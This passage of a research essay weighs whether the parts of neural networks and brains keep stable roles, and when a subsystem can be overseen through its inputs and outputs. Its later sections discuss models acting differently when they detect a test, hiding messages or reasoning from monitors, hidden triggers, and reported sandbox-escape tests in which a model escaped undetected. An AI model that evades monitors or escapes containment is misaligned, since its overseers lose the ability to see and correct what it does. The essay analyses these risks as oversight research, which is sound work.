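The modules had sensible topics, such as programming, mathematics and writing. When Yu and colleagues raised K from 10 to 20, a module for algorithmic programming was replaced by narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code and one for software and systems. Writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions inside the model.

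It could also be a result of asking for more modules. The analyst chooses K, and the score can't show which K is right. With N neurons and M texts in modules of equal size, B equals NM/K², so doubling K cuts B to a quarter however the model is organised. In the largest model, B fell from 35.9 million to 8.9 million, almost exactly a quarter of its earlier value, and the overall score fell with it although ξ rose. The method also assigns each neuron to exactly one module, so the modules would not overlap even if the functions did.

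Splitting into sensible subtopics is weak evidence of hierarchy, because it would also happen if the neurons' preferences varied smoothly. Someone can divide a rainbow into five bands or ten, and the narrow bands will fit inside the broad ones even though the light has no boundaries. A better test would be to measure what share of the neurons in the debugging module came from the old programming module. With ten equal modules, chance would give about 10%, while a true hierarchy should give nearly 100%. Yu and colleagues rely on plots and topic labels instead.

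Yu and colleagues' comparison with other methods gives another reason for caution. They trained a classifier to guess a text's category from the average activity of each module. With 20 modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 82% of the time. It was right 79% of the time using a different division produced by K-means, a standard clustering method. Both divisions contain information about what the model is doing, but there is little reason to treat either as the model's own set of parts, especially as the tests measure activity and don't disable any module.

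### Do features and circuits recur?

Since 2023 many researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find parts that are easier to label than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activity h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction called a feature, and most of the strengths fᵢ are zero for any given token. Training makes the sum close to h while keeping the number of active features low.

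If the features were the model's real parts, retraining the autoencoder should find them again. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activity from an 8-billion-parameter model, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only about 30% of them matched. Paulo and Belrose concluded that such features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity but shouldn't be taken for a complete list of what the model uses. The features that didn't recur may still be real, since each run might find a different part of a longer list. But an auditor who relied on one run might miss features that another would have found.

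Features also depend on the length of the list, since longer lists tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones, much as Yu and colleagues' modules split. A feature for a broad category can have exceptions that its label doesn't show. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found features that seemed to mark words beginning with a particular letter but failed to activate for some of those words, because features for the specific words marked the letter instead.

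Circuits seem to last better through fine-tuning. In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how a model tracks which object is in which box. They found that mainly the same circuit did this before and after fine-tuning, which made the existing mechanism work better. In 2025, Xu Wang and colleagues studied mathematical tasks that the model learned to do much better. They found that most components stayed in the circuit, but the connections between them changed a lot. The difference may come from how much each model had to learn. If so, old labels are a good starting point after light fine-tuning but need more checking after training that adds a new ability.

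Circuit components are less stable early in training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several circuits through training and found that the algorithm could stay the same while different attention heads took over steps in it. When that happened, a label saying that one particular head copies the name would have become false, even though some head still copied it.

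### The case for single neurons

Neurons have one clear advantage over clusters and features, since every analyst of a model starts with the same list of them. Researchers had mostly given up on them because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

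In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to establish that view, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that in a model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

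On this account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-like shape. This explanation can be tested on other images. As it predicts, the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times.

Cammarata's earlier project, in 2023, judged only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. That figure is not directly comparable with the 90%, which comes from a newer model. In a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70%. The tools and the standard of judgement have also changed, and Cammarata warns that the number depends on what counts as one thing and how much weight weak activity is given. Nanda objects that the standard is too loose, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

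Other results support neurons as the parts to use, without depending on that judgement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a circuit needs no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote descriptions of neurons and gave them to a second model. Using a description, that model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When it used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activity token by token, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablation.

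Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on neurons' strong responses, which are the easiest to label. But an average can hide rare failures. It would also rise by 2.9% if the error became 30 times as large on one token in a thousand and stayed the same on all the others, and someone looking for a rare dangerous behaviour would care about that one token. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic, such as one that usually represents Colorado but occasionally represents tornadoes.

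*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter model fires on questions about password cracking and about the Gospels, which seems like an arbitrary mixture. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

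The design of a transformer gives neurons a kind of stability, because a neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the stream, multiplied by its current activation. Until someone retrains the model, the context can change only the size and sign of that contribution. Shone and Dunlap also found that a contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But a fixed contribution can serve different purposes, because later layers may combine it with different things. For example, adding "John" could be part of a harmless answer about the Bible or part of an attack on a password file.

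So neurons may be stable parts but still not correspond to abilities. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. An auditor would have to understand the combination, and there are vastly more combinations than neurons.

Some researchers think that even a neuron is too large a unit. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that many neurons respond to several distinct and often unrelated patterns, which makes a single description of each neuron too vague. Haider (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, assigns concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation. Intervening on one range changed the target concept and damaged other concepts much less than disabling the neuron did. This need not conflict with the Goodfire results, which mainly concern strong activity, but a neuron's label may need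 to specify the level of activity it applies to.

There is less evidence about further training. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compare fine-tuned models with their original versions and conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If that holds widely, neuron labels would still apply after fine-tuning, and an auditor could look for known neurons being used in new ways. The finding wouldn't help an auditor compare models trained separately from the start. Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from different random starting points and found in 2024 that only 1–5% of neurons had consistent counterparts across them.

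The late-2026 results make a good case that neurons are usable parts for auditing and steering a model, but they don't yet give a description that holds in all contexts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability was supposed to help anticipate problems in unexpected situations, including ones unlike the training data. Descriptions that researchers derive from and test on ordinary text are weakest in those situations.

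### Brain regions that keep their roles

Brains provide some of the best evidence that parts can have lasting roles. In 2016, Kyle Mahowald and Evelina Fedorenko reported on scans of 150 people reading sentences and lists of made-up words. The strength and extent of the language response varied between people but were stable within each person, including from one scanning session to another. Marius Peelen and Paul Downing found in 2005 that face-selective regions appeared in nearly the same place when they scanned the same people again.

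Single neurons can be just as steady. In 2014 David McMahon and colleagues recorded from face-selective neurons in macaques and found some whose responses to a set of images hardly changed for up to a year.

This is evidence for a stable boundary, and it is stronger than anything sparse autoencoders have provided across training runs. But researchers find the region again by repeating the same comparison, such as sentences versus made-up words. This shows that the region's response to that comparison is stable, but not what else the region does. A label for a part of a language model has to cover the part's other functions too.

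### Reuse, drift and reorganisation

Many brain regions contribute to many different abilities. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson analysed more than 1,400 brain-imaging experiments from eleven areas of research, including vision, language, memory and emotion. A typical large region of cortex was active in experiments from about nine of the eleven areas. He attributes this to neural reuse, in which evolution and learning put existing circuits to new uses instead of building a new circuit for each ability. On this account, abilities differ mostly in which regions work together.

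Part of this overlap comes from the method. The regions were large, and combining results from many people blurs boundaries whose positions vary slightly from person to person. Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher showed in 2012 that Broca's area, a region known for its role in speech, contains a part that responds selectively to language beside a part of the multiple-demand system. A study that averages over the area would find one region with many uses. In Anderson's data, smaller regions did serve fewer kinds of task, but typically still more than one.

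Neural reuse is compatible with stable labels, because a region may perform the same operation in each task, just as a single neuron detects a V-like shape in both cats and cars. The label would then have to name the operation, so "language region" and "deception neuron" would be the wrong sort of label. But an analyst can make almost any label fit by wording it more abstractly. "Integrates information" fits every task and predicts nothing. The V-shape label avoids this problem because it also predicts which images will leave the neuron inactive.

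In some cases the operation changes as well. Scott Hooper and Maurice Moulins reported in 1989 that sensory input can switch a neuron in the lobster's digestive system from the network that produces one rhythm to a network that produces another, without any change in wiring. A researcher who recorded the neuron in only one state would confidently assign it to the wrong group for the other state, as with P1 and P2 in the toy system.

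The code that neurons use can also change while the task stays the same, which researchers call representational drift. In a 2021 study, Carl Schoonover, Sarah Ohashi and colleagues recorded from the smell cortex of mice for several weeks. On any given day, they could tell from the neurons' activity which odour the mouse was smelling, but a readout trained on the first day was little better than guessing after 32 days.

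Drift doesn't affect everything equally, as the macaque face neurons show. Sometimes a pattern of activity across many neurons also stays stable while the individual neurons drift. Juan Gallego and colleagues found in 2020 that when monkeys made the same reaching movements for up to two years, activity in a subspace of the motor areas stayed stable, although the recorded neurons changed. The researchers had to realign the subspace from one day to the next to see this stability.

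A language model with fixed weights can't drift in this way, so the brain is harder to monitor in this respect. But if developers keep training the model after deployment, a monitor built on the old version may need realigning. They can realign it only if they still know the right answer for some examples, as Gallego and colleagues knew which movement each monkey was making.

The biggest change of role occurs in people blind from birth. Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2011 that parts of their visual cortex respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, much as language regions do. These areas also seem to contribute to language. In 2004, Amir Amedi and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of blind and sighted people while they thought of a verb to go with a noun. The pulses caused more errors, mostly in meaning, in the blind participants but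 not in the sighted ones.

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that such cases mostly reveal abilities the tissue already had, which different inputs or more practice then strengthen, rather than a region taking on a new role. This is plausible because visual cortex receives connections from many other areas even in sighted people. Their account would be consistent with the region having a fixed underlying operation. But the label "visual cortex", which described the region well in nearly every brain that anyone had examined, would still fail in a brain with a different history of inputs. Labels for the parts of a model depend on its training in the same way.

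### The case against localisation

Stephanie Noble and colleagues make a more general objection in *The tip of the iceberg* (2024), which calls on neuroscientists to stop looking for the particular regions behind complex mental abilities. They argue that brain maps show a few isolated spots largely because studies are too small to detect weaker effects. Studies with enough data find widespread effects.

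The statistics behind this are simple. Researchers usually report a region if its test statistic t passes a threshold. For a comparison within n people, t is roughly

t ≈ d√n,

where d is the size of the effect relative to how much it varies between people. Suppose that the threshold is 3.5, that one region has a strong effect of 0.8, and that fifty others have weak effects of 0.3. With 20 people, t is about 3.6 in the first region and 1.3 in the others, so the map will tend to show a single spot. With 400 people, t is 16 and 6, and all 51 regions appear. The brain is the same in both studies.

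In 2012, Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues spent many hours scanning three people doing one simple visual task. After averaging all the data, they found activity linked to the timing of the task in more than 95% of the brain.

Defenders of localisation can reply that a region may respond during a task without contributing to it. Nobody thinks that 95% of the brain is necessary for a simple visual task, and some of those responses probably reflect alertness, preparation for movement or changes in blood flow. A region with an effect size of 0.8 also still differs from one with 0.3, however many people take part. Injuries that take away only face recognition provide independent support for localisation. And for functions such as language, scans of single people repeatedly find the same regions, which would be surprising if those regions were accidents of small samples.

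This reply seems right about the existence of specialised regions. But Noble and colleagues are right that a map of the strongest effects doesn't show everything involved, which matters more for interpretability. Lists of top neurons in language models also depend on a cutoff, and when Han and colleagues disabled the top neurons for one task, much of the ability to do similar tasks survived. An auditor may need only the strongest parts to read a variable or find a clue. But to conclude that a model isn't planning something, the auditor would also need to know about the weak effects below the cutoff, and localised brain regions give no reason to think those effects can be ignored.

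## When can a subsystem be overseen through its inputs and outputs?

Overseeing a network by reading its internals requires labels that hold on new inputs. A supervisor might avoid that requirement by checking only what enters and leaves a risky part. This check fails if information can also pass through a route the supervisor doesn't monitor, so the part must be encapsulated, with all its inputs and outputs passing through known channels. Ordinary language models do nothing to enforce encapsulation, and the evidence for it in brains is narrower than this kind of supervision needs.

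### What a module can consult

Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* lists nine typical features of a module, including speed, automatic operation, a fixed place in the brain and encapsulation. A system can lack some of these and still count as a module, but encapsulation is close to essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an encapsulated system as one that can use only its inputs and the information it stores. Fodor's example is the system that works out the grammar of what someone hears. It can draw on the sounds and its own knowledge of the language, but not on anything else the listener knows.

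The standard example from vision is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. The illusion shows only that one piece of knowledge doesn't reach one computation, and other outside information might still reach it.

Specialisation limits which problems a part handles, and encapsulation limits what information it can use. An adviser who answers only tax questions but reads everything is specialised without being encapsulated, and a clerk who answers any question but only from one filing cabinet is the reverse. *Modularity in Cognition* defines a module by its specialisation, so a module in that sense could have access to any information.

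Encapsulation also doesn't depend on location. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), the psychologists Firestone and Scholl pointed out that Microsoft Word is encapsulated from Tetris whether or not anyone can tell the two apart in the computer's circuits.

Fodor thought that only perception and language were encapsulated. He argued that the systems that form beliefs could not be, because any fact might be relevant to any belief, as when a discovery in botany affects a theory in astronomy. A belief's plausibility also depends on how well it fits with everything else a person believes. An encapsulated system has restricted access to information, so it couldn't take all this into account. The same argument seems to apply to planning and to deciding whether to deceive someone, which are the functions a supervisor would most want to check.

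The philosopher Peter Carruthers avoids this conclusion by weakening the requirement, so that a module can use some outside information but not all of it. His definition may describe the mind well, but it helps a supervisor only if someone knows which information the module can use. A module that normally uses very little outside information might still be able to use other information in an important case.

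### Why the list has to be complete

Suppose one part of a network approves or rejects loans. The supervisor sees each application x and each decision y, and assumes that y depends only on x. In fact the part also reads a signal r elsewhere in the network, so that

y = f(x, r).

If r represents "this looks like a test", the part could make 10,000 fair decisions during testing and unfair ones afterwards. The supervisor's records would contain identical applications with different outcomes and no explanation for the difference. The stored record in the toy system of colours and shapes caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

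An unlisted output is just as serious. The loan part might send its decision to the supervisor and also add a signal to the residual stream that a later part uses to choose whom to contact. A supervisor who checked every decision would still miss that signal. Fodor treated the flow of information out of a module as separate from encapsulation. When people understand speech, for example, they become aware of the meaning but not of the steps that produced it. A supervisor needs limits on both what flows into a part and what flows out. But if those limits keep the rest of the system from accessing the part's steps, the system can't report on those steps accurately.

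Even an output on the list can carry hidden information, because a model might conceal it in ordinary-looking text, which is called steganography. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats how much a model could hide this way as an open question. The agenda notes that the strongest known methods usually need much deeper computation than a language model performs in one step, so it is unclear whether a network could learn them.

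Encapsulation doesn't make a part predictable either. Someone could train a fully encapsulated part to misbehave when a rare phrase appears in its listed input, and according to the same agenda, it might be impossible to detect such a trigger in advance. But if the supervisor logs every input, an investigator can replay the log afterward and find the phrase that caused the misbehavior. That might be impossible if the trigger came through an unknown channel.

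### Removable parts that read everything

Causal separability depends on what happens to other functions when a part stops working, whereas encapsulation depends on what can reach the part while it works, so a network can have either one without the other.

GRAM trains removable modules for topics such as virology. An engineer can switch off the virology module and keep most of the model's other abilities. But in the formula that Roland and colleagues give for each layer, the core and every active module receive the same full input, h_in. While the virology module is on, it can therefore read anything in the stream at that layer, including information about who the user is or what the model is about to do.

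By contrast, the first layer of an ordinary image classifier takes only the image as input, so a supervisor can list everything it uses. But every later layer depends on it, so removing it would destroy all the network's abilities.

| | Other functions survive its removal | Other functions fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, known inputs | A separate translation program that an assistant can call | First layer of an image classifier |
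| Can read the whole stream | GRAM module | GRAM core |

A successful ablation therefore gives no assurance that a supervisor at the boundary would see everything that matters.

### Measuring what passes between parts

Since a wiring map doesn't show how much information a connection carries, some AI safety researchers have proposed measuring the flow directly, in bits. Suppose a part reacts only to whether an incoming signal is on or off. If the signal is on for half of all inputs, it carries

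−0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit

per input. If it is on for 90% of inputs, it carries

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits,

because the receiving part could usually have guessed it.

The mutual information between the activity of parts B and C, the obvious measure of communication between them, can be high even when they never communicate. If B counts the umbrellas in a photograph and C judges how dark the sky is, their activity will match somewhat because it rains under dark skies. Subtracting whatever both parts share with the photograph doesn't help. The photograph determines the activity of every part, so the subtraction always leaves zero, even when C uses B's result. For example, suppose the input is 12, B divides it by 3, and C adds B's answer to the input to get 16. C depends on B, but the subtraction still leaves zero because B's answer can be worked out from the input.

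The proposed solution is to intervene. The experimenter sets B to a value b, regardless of the input, and records how C responds. The flow from B to C is then

flow(B → C) = Σ p(b) p(c | do(b)) log₂ [ p(c | do(b)) / p(c) ],

where the sum runs over all values b and c. Here p(b) is how often B normally takes the value b, "do(b)" means that the experimenter has set it to b, and p(c) is how often C takes the value c across all these runs. The umbrella counter now gets a score of zero, because changing its count has no effect on the judgement of the sky.

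This is a better starting point for supervision than counting connections, because it is about whether one part can change another. But the formula was proposed without proof that it was right, and had been tried only on a simple thought experiment with coin tosses. It was also unclear which values to give B. The proposal was to use the values B normally takes but assign them to inputs at random, which can create the unnatural combinations of activity that make ablations misleading.

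The formula can also miss a dependence completely. Suppose C is on when exactly one of two signals, B and K, is on, and K behaves like a fair coin. Whatever value the experimenter gives B, C is on half the time, so the measured flow from B is zero. But changing B always changes C if the input and K are held fixed, so an experimenter can find the dependence that way.

For safety, the biggest problem is that the measure is an average. A warning signal that is on for one input in a million carries only about 0.00002 bits per input, yet it could determine whether the model behaves well on that input. A supervisor would do better to use the connection's capacity, which is the most information it could carry per input. For a reliable on-off signal, the capacity is 1 bit, however rarely the signal is on.

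The researchers also sketched a score for the modularity of a whole network. It is calculated over every way of splitting the network into two parts, by dividing the average flow between the parts by the minimum. A network with an average of 20 bits and a minimum of 2 would score 10, and so would one with an average of 1,000 bits and a minimum of 100, but a supervisor of the second network would have 50 times as much to check. No one could try every split, since even 100 units can form two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. The search also covers only groups of neurons, although the real parts may be subspaces.

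### Reading the messages

If two parts do exchange information, a supervisor could try to read it. Some safety researchers argue that these internal interfaces would be the most useful part of a network to study. Suppose one part recognises objects and another plans how to move around them. They can work together only if the planner responds to messages consistently, so the signal that means "cup on the left" today has to mean the same tomorrow. Someone who worked out the format could then read every message that uses it, including new ones. Changing a message should also have fewer side effects than changing the parts.

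The most valuable interface to read would be between a model's knowledge of the world and its planning, or between a planner's earlier and later steps. Either might reveal a harmful plan before the model acts on it.

The argument for consistent formats is sensible, and Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers gives it some support. But it assumes that the network has distinct parts that need to exchange messages. A network could also use a different format for each pair of parts, which would multiply the work of decoding. Ordinary training also doesn't keep a message on one channel. Every layer of a transformer writes to the same stream, so a supervisor who had decoded the planner's main input would still need to rule out other inputs.

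### Do beliefs change what people see?

Vision is the best-studied candidate for an encapsulated system, and researchers have argued for decades about whether it qualifies. Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting that beliefs, desires, emotions or similar states change what people see, and they argue that none of these papers provides convincing evidence. According to these papers, a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper, remembering an unethical act makes a room look darker, and a grey picture of a banana looks slightly yellow.

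Firestone and Scholl repeated several of the experiments with small changes. In the original study of unethical acts, people rated the brightness of a room by choosing a number. In the new version, people chose a matching grey patch instead. If remembering an unethical act made everything look darker, it would darken the patches too, and these people would pick the same patch as anyone else. They still picked a darker one, so the effect could not come from how the room looked.

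Other effects seem to come from people guessing what the experimenter wants. When researchers handed people a backpack without explanation and asked them to judge how steep a hill was, more than three quarters guessed the backpack was supposed to change their answer. When the researchers said it held electrodes, the backpack no longer affected people's judgments. These tests are persuasive about the studies they cover, but they are weaker evidence about the many similar studies that nobody has repeated in this way.

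The journal published 34 replies from 103 researchers. Many objected that the brain has extensive feedback connections, which carry signals from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones. Vinson, Abney and colleagues note in *Perception, As You Make It* (2017) that these signals routinely alter activity in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes. Firestone and Scholl accept that the connections exist, but reply that a theory in which feedback can affect everything doesn't explain why illusions persist even when people know they are illusions. Vinson and colleagues concede that thinking can't make straight lines look curved.

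One of the replies, by Moshe Gur, supports encapsulation by considering what the feedback could carry. People can see details as small as a freckle, and only the primary visual cortex represents space that finely. Feedback reaches it through areas whose neurons each respond to a patch of the visual field at least as large as a palm at arm's length. Gur concludes that beliefs have no way to alter fine detail. His argument shows that a connection's capacity can be more informative than its existence. It leaves open whether feedback could change something coarser, such as the overall colour or brightness of a large object.

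Even if Firestone and Scholl were right about every study, a supervisor could not be sure of having recorded everything that influences vision. They ask whether thinking changes seeing, so they set aside influences from hearing and attention. But people who see one flash of light and hear two beeps often report two flashes. A supervisor who recorded only the light reaching their eyes could not explain the second flash. Vision might therefore be unaffected by beliefs and still not be encapsulated in the sense that supervision requires.

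Redrawing a system's boundary can sometimes restore encapsulation. In the McGurk effect, people watch a mouth form "ga" while a recording plays "ba", and they hear "da". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that speech perception could still be encapsulated if it is a single system that takes in both sights and sounds. A supervisor could likewise enlarge a subsystem until its listed inputs include every known one. But a larger subsystem does more inside, so checking its inputs and outputs reveals less about any one function, and if it grows to include the whole network, the supervisor is no longer overseeing a subsystem.

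The boundary may also change with experience. People in some cultures, including hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert, are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, and in the groups studied, children are more susceptible than adults. One explanation is that vision can't use a person's current beliefs but adapts to the surroundings in which the person grows up. Similarly, further training could change how a part of a network responds to its listed inputs without changing the list, so the supervisor would have to repeat the tests.

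### What scans and lesions don't measure

The dispute about vision relies on special experiments because the usual brain evidence, from scans and lesions, doesn't measure what information a system can access. Suppose one face-recognition system uses only the image from the eyes, while another also uses knowledge of whom the person expects to meet. Both would be active for faces but not for houses, and damage to either could impair face recognition without impairing object recognition. Scans and lesions could therefore produce identical results for the two systems, although only the first is encapsulated.

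To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the expectation while keeping the image the same, and see whether the system's response changed. Chen and colleagues came close to this test when they silenced one hemisphere in mice and measured how much of the choice signal remained in the other. Their result is direct evidence about influence across a boundary, but only for one source in one task. To establish encapsulation, researchers would need a negative result for every source that might matter.

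Feedback connections can't settle the question either, because influence doesn't always pass along a chain. Some theories describe the brain as a hierarchy in which each level sends predictions to the one below. Critics of encapsulation infer from these theories that high-level beliefs must reach the lowest levels of vision. The philosopher Zoe Drayson replies that the top level may change the middle one, and the middle one the bottom, without any change at the top making a difference to the bottom. For example, the bottom level might respond only to a feature of the middle level that the top level never alters. A chain of connections therefore gives a supervisor a reason to test for influence, but doesn't establish that there is any.

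### Written reasoning as a partial interface

Language models do have one boundary that people can read, the chain of thought. Many models write out this reasoning before they answer or act, and use it in later steps. In a test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, the model decided in its chain of thought against attacking a compiler (the program that turns source code into software) because a research paper might then make it famous as a deceptive AI. The blogger thezvi quotes this in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a reason for caution. The model's actions alone would show that it had behaved well, but not its apparent concern for its reputation.

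Written reasoning is only a partial interface, because a transformer also passes information between tokens through its internal activations. But within the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a computation with more consecutive steps than the model has layers must pass through a written token to continue. In a model with 60 layers, a computation with 600 consecutive steps, each taking one layer, would have to pass through the text at least nine times. A reader may still not understand that text, and a computation short enough to fit within the layers need not appear in it at all.

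Training could also change what a model writes without changing what it does. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning it. A supervisor who reads only the reasoning would see the same improvement in both cases.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been tracking how much people can still learn in this way. Its *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible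 were already weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that can solve harder problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any steps, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. This makes written reasoning less useful as a boundary for oversight, even if no model tries to hide anything, because more of the work can happen before any text appears.

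The evidence about hiding comes from tests in which researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this, but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 points out that the findings don't show how often models hide content in ordinary use. thezvi reports a similar limit on hiding for Argon, which could often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it had a motive to, but did worse on hard tasks as a result. We would expect this if models still depend on written reasoning for hard tasks.

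AISI also tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions. Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. Monitoring actions is therefore still useful, but even a complete record of them is not enough if the monitor fails to recognise their purpose.

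### Supervision without a sealed boundary

Supervisors may not need to seal off a part of an artificial network to oversee it, because an engineer can record every activation in the network, which nobody can do in a brain. If a part that approves loans depends on a hidden signal that means "this looks like a test", the engineer can look for that signal directly.

This reply removes the need for encapsulation in many cases. But the supervisor must then read the signal accurately in new situations, which requires the stable functional boundary that interpretability has trouble providing. Checking for a known signal is also easier than showing that no other signal matters.

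A supervisor can also do without a full account of a part's inputs by strictly limiting its outputs. A part that can only answer yes or no, a thousand times a day, can send at most 1,000 bits a day, however much it reads or plans. At that rate, it would need more than four million years to copy out a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights. A narrow channel is therefore enough to prevent the theft of large amounts of data, provided the part has no other channel.

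A narrow channel gives much less protection when one answer can do serious harm. A single wrong "yes" could approve a dangerous experiment or a fraudulent payment. The supervisor would need to check important answers independently or limit what a "yes" can set in motion. Both safeguards are outside the part, and neither requires anyone to establish what information the part used.

Engineers who need encapsulation can build it by running the risky function as a separate model. The rest of the system sends that model text through a channel the engineers control, and the model has no access to the other models' activations. The models are then separate in the way Word and Tetris are, whether or not any of them has modules inside it. The engineers' list of the model's inputs stays complete only while they restrict what it can reach. If they give it a web browser or a memory that other programs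 can edit, anyone who can edit that memory or a page the model reads can also change what the model does.
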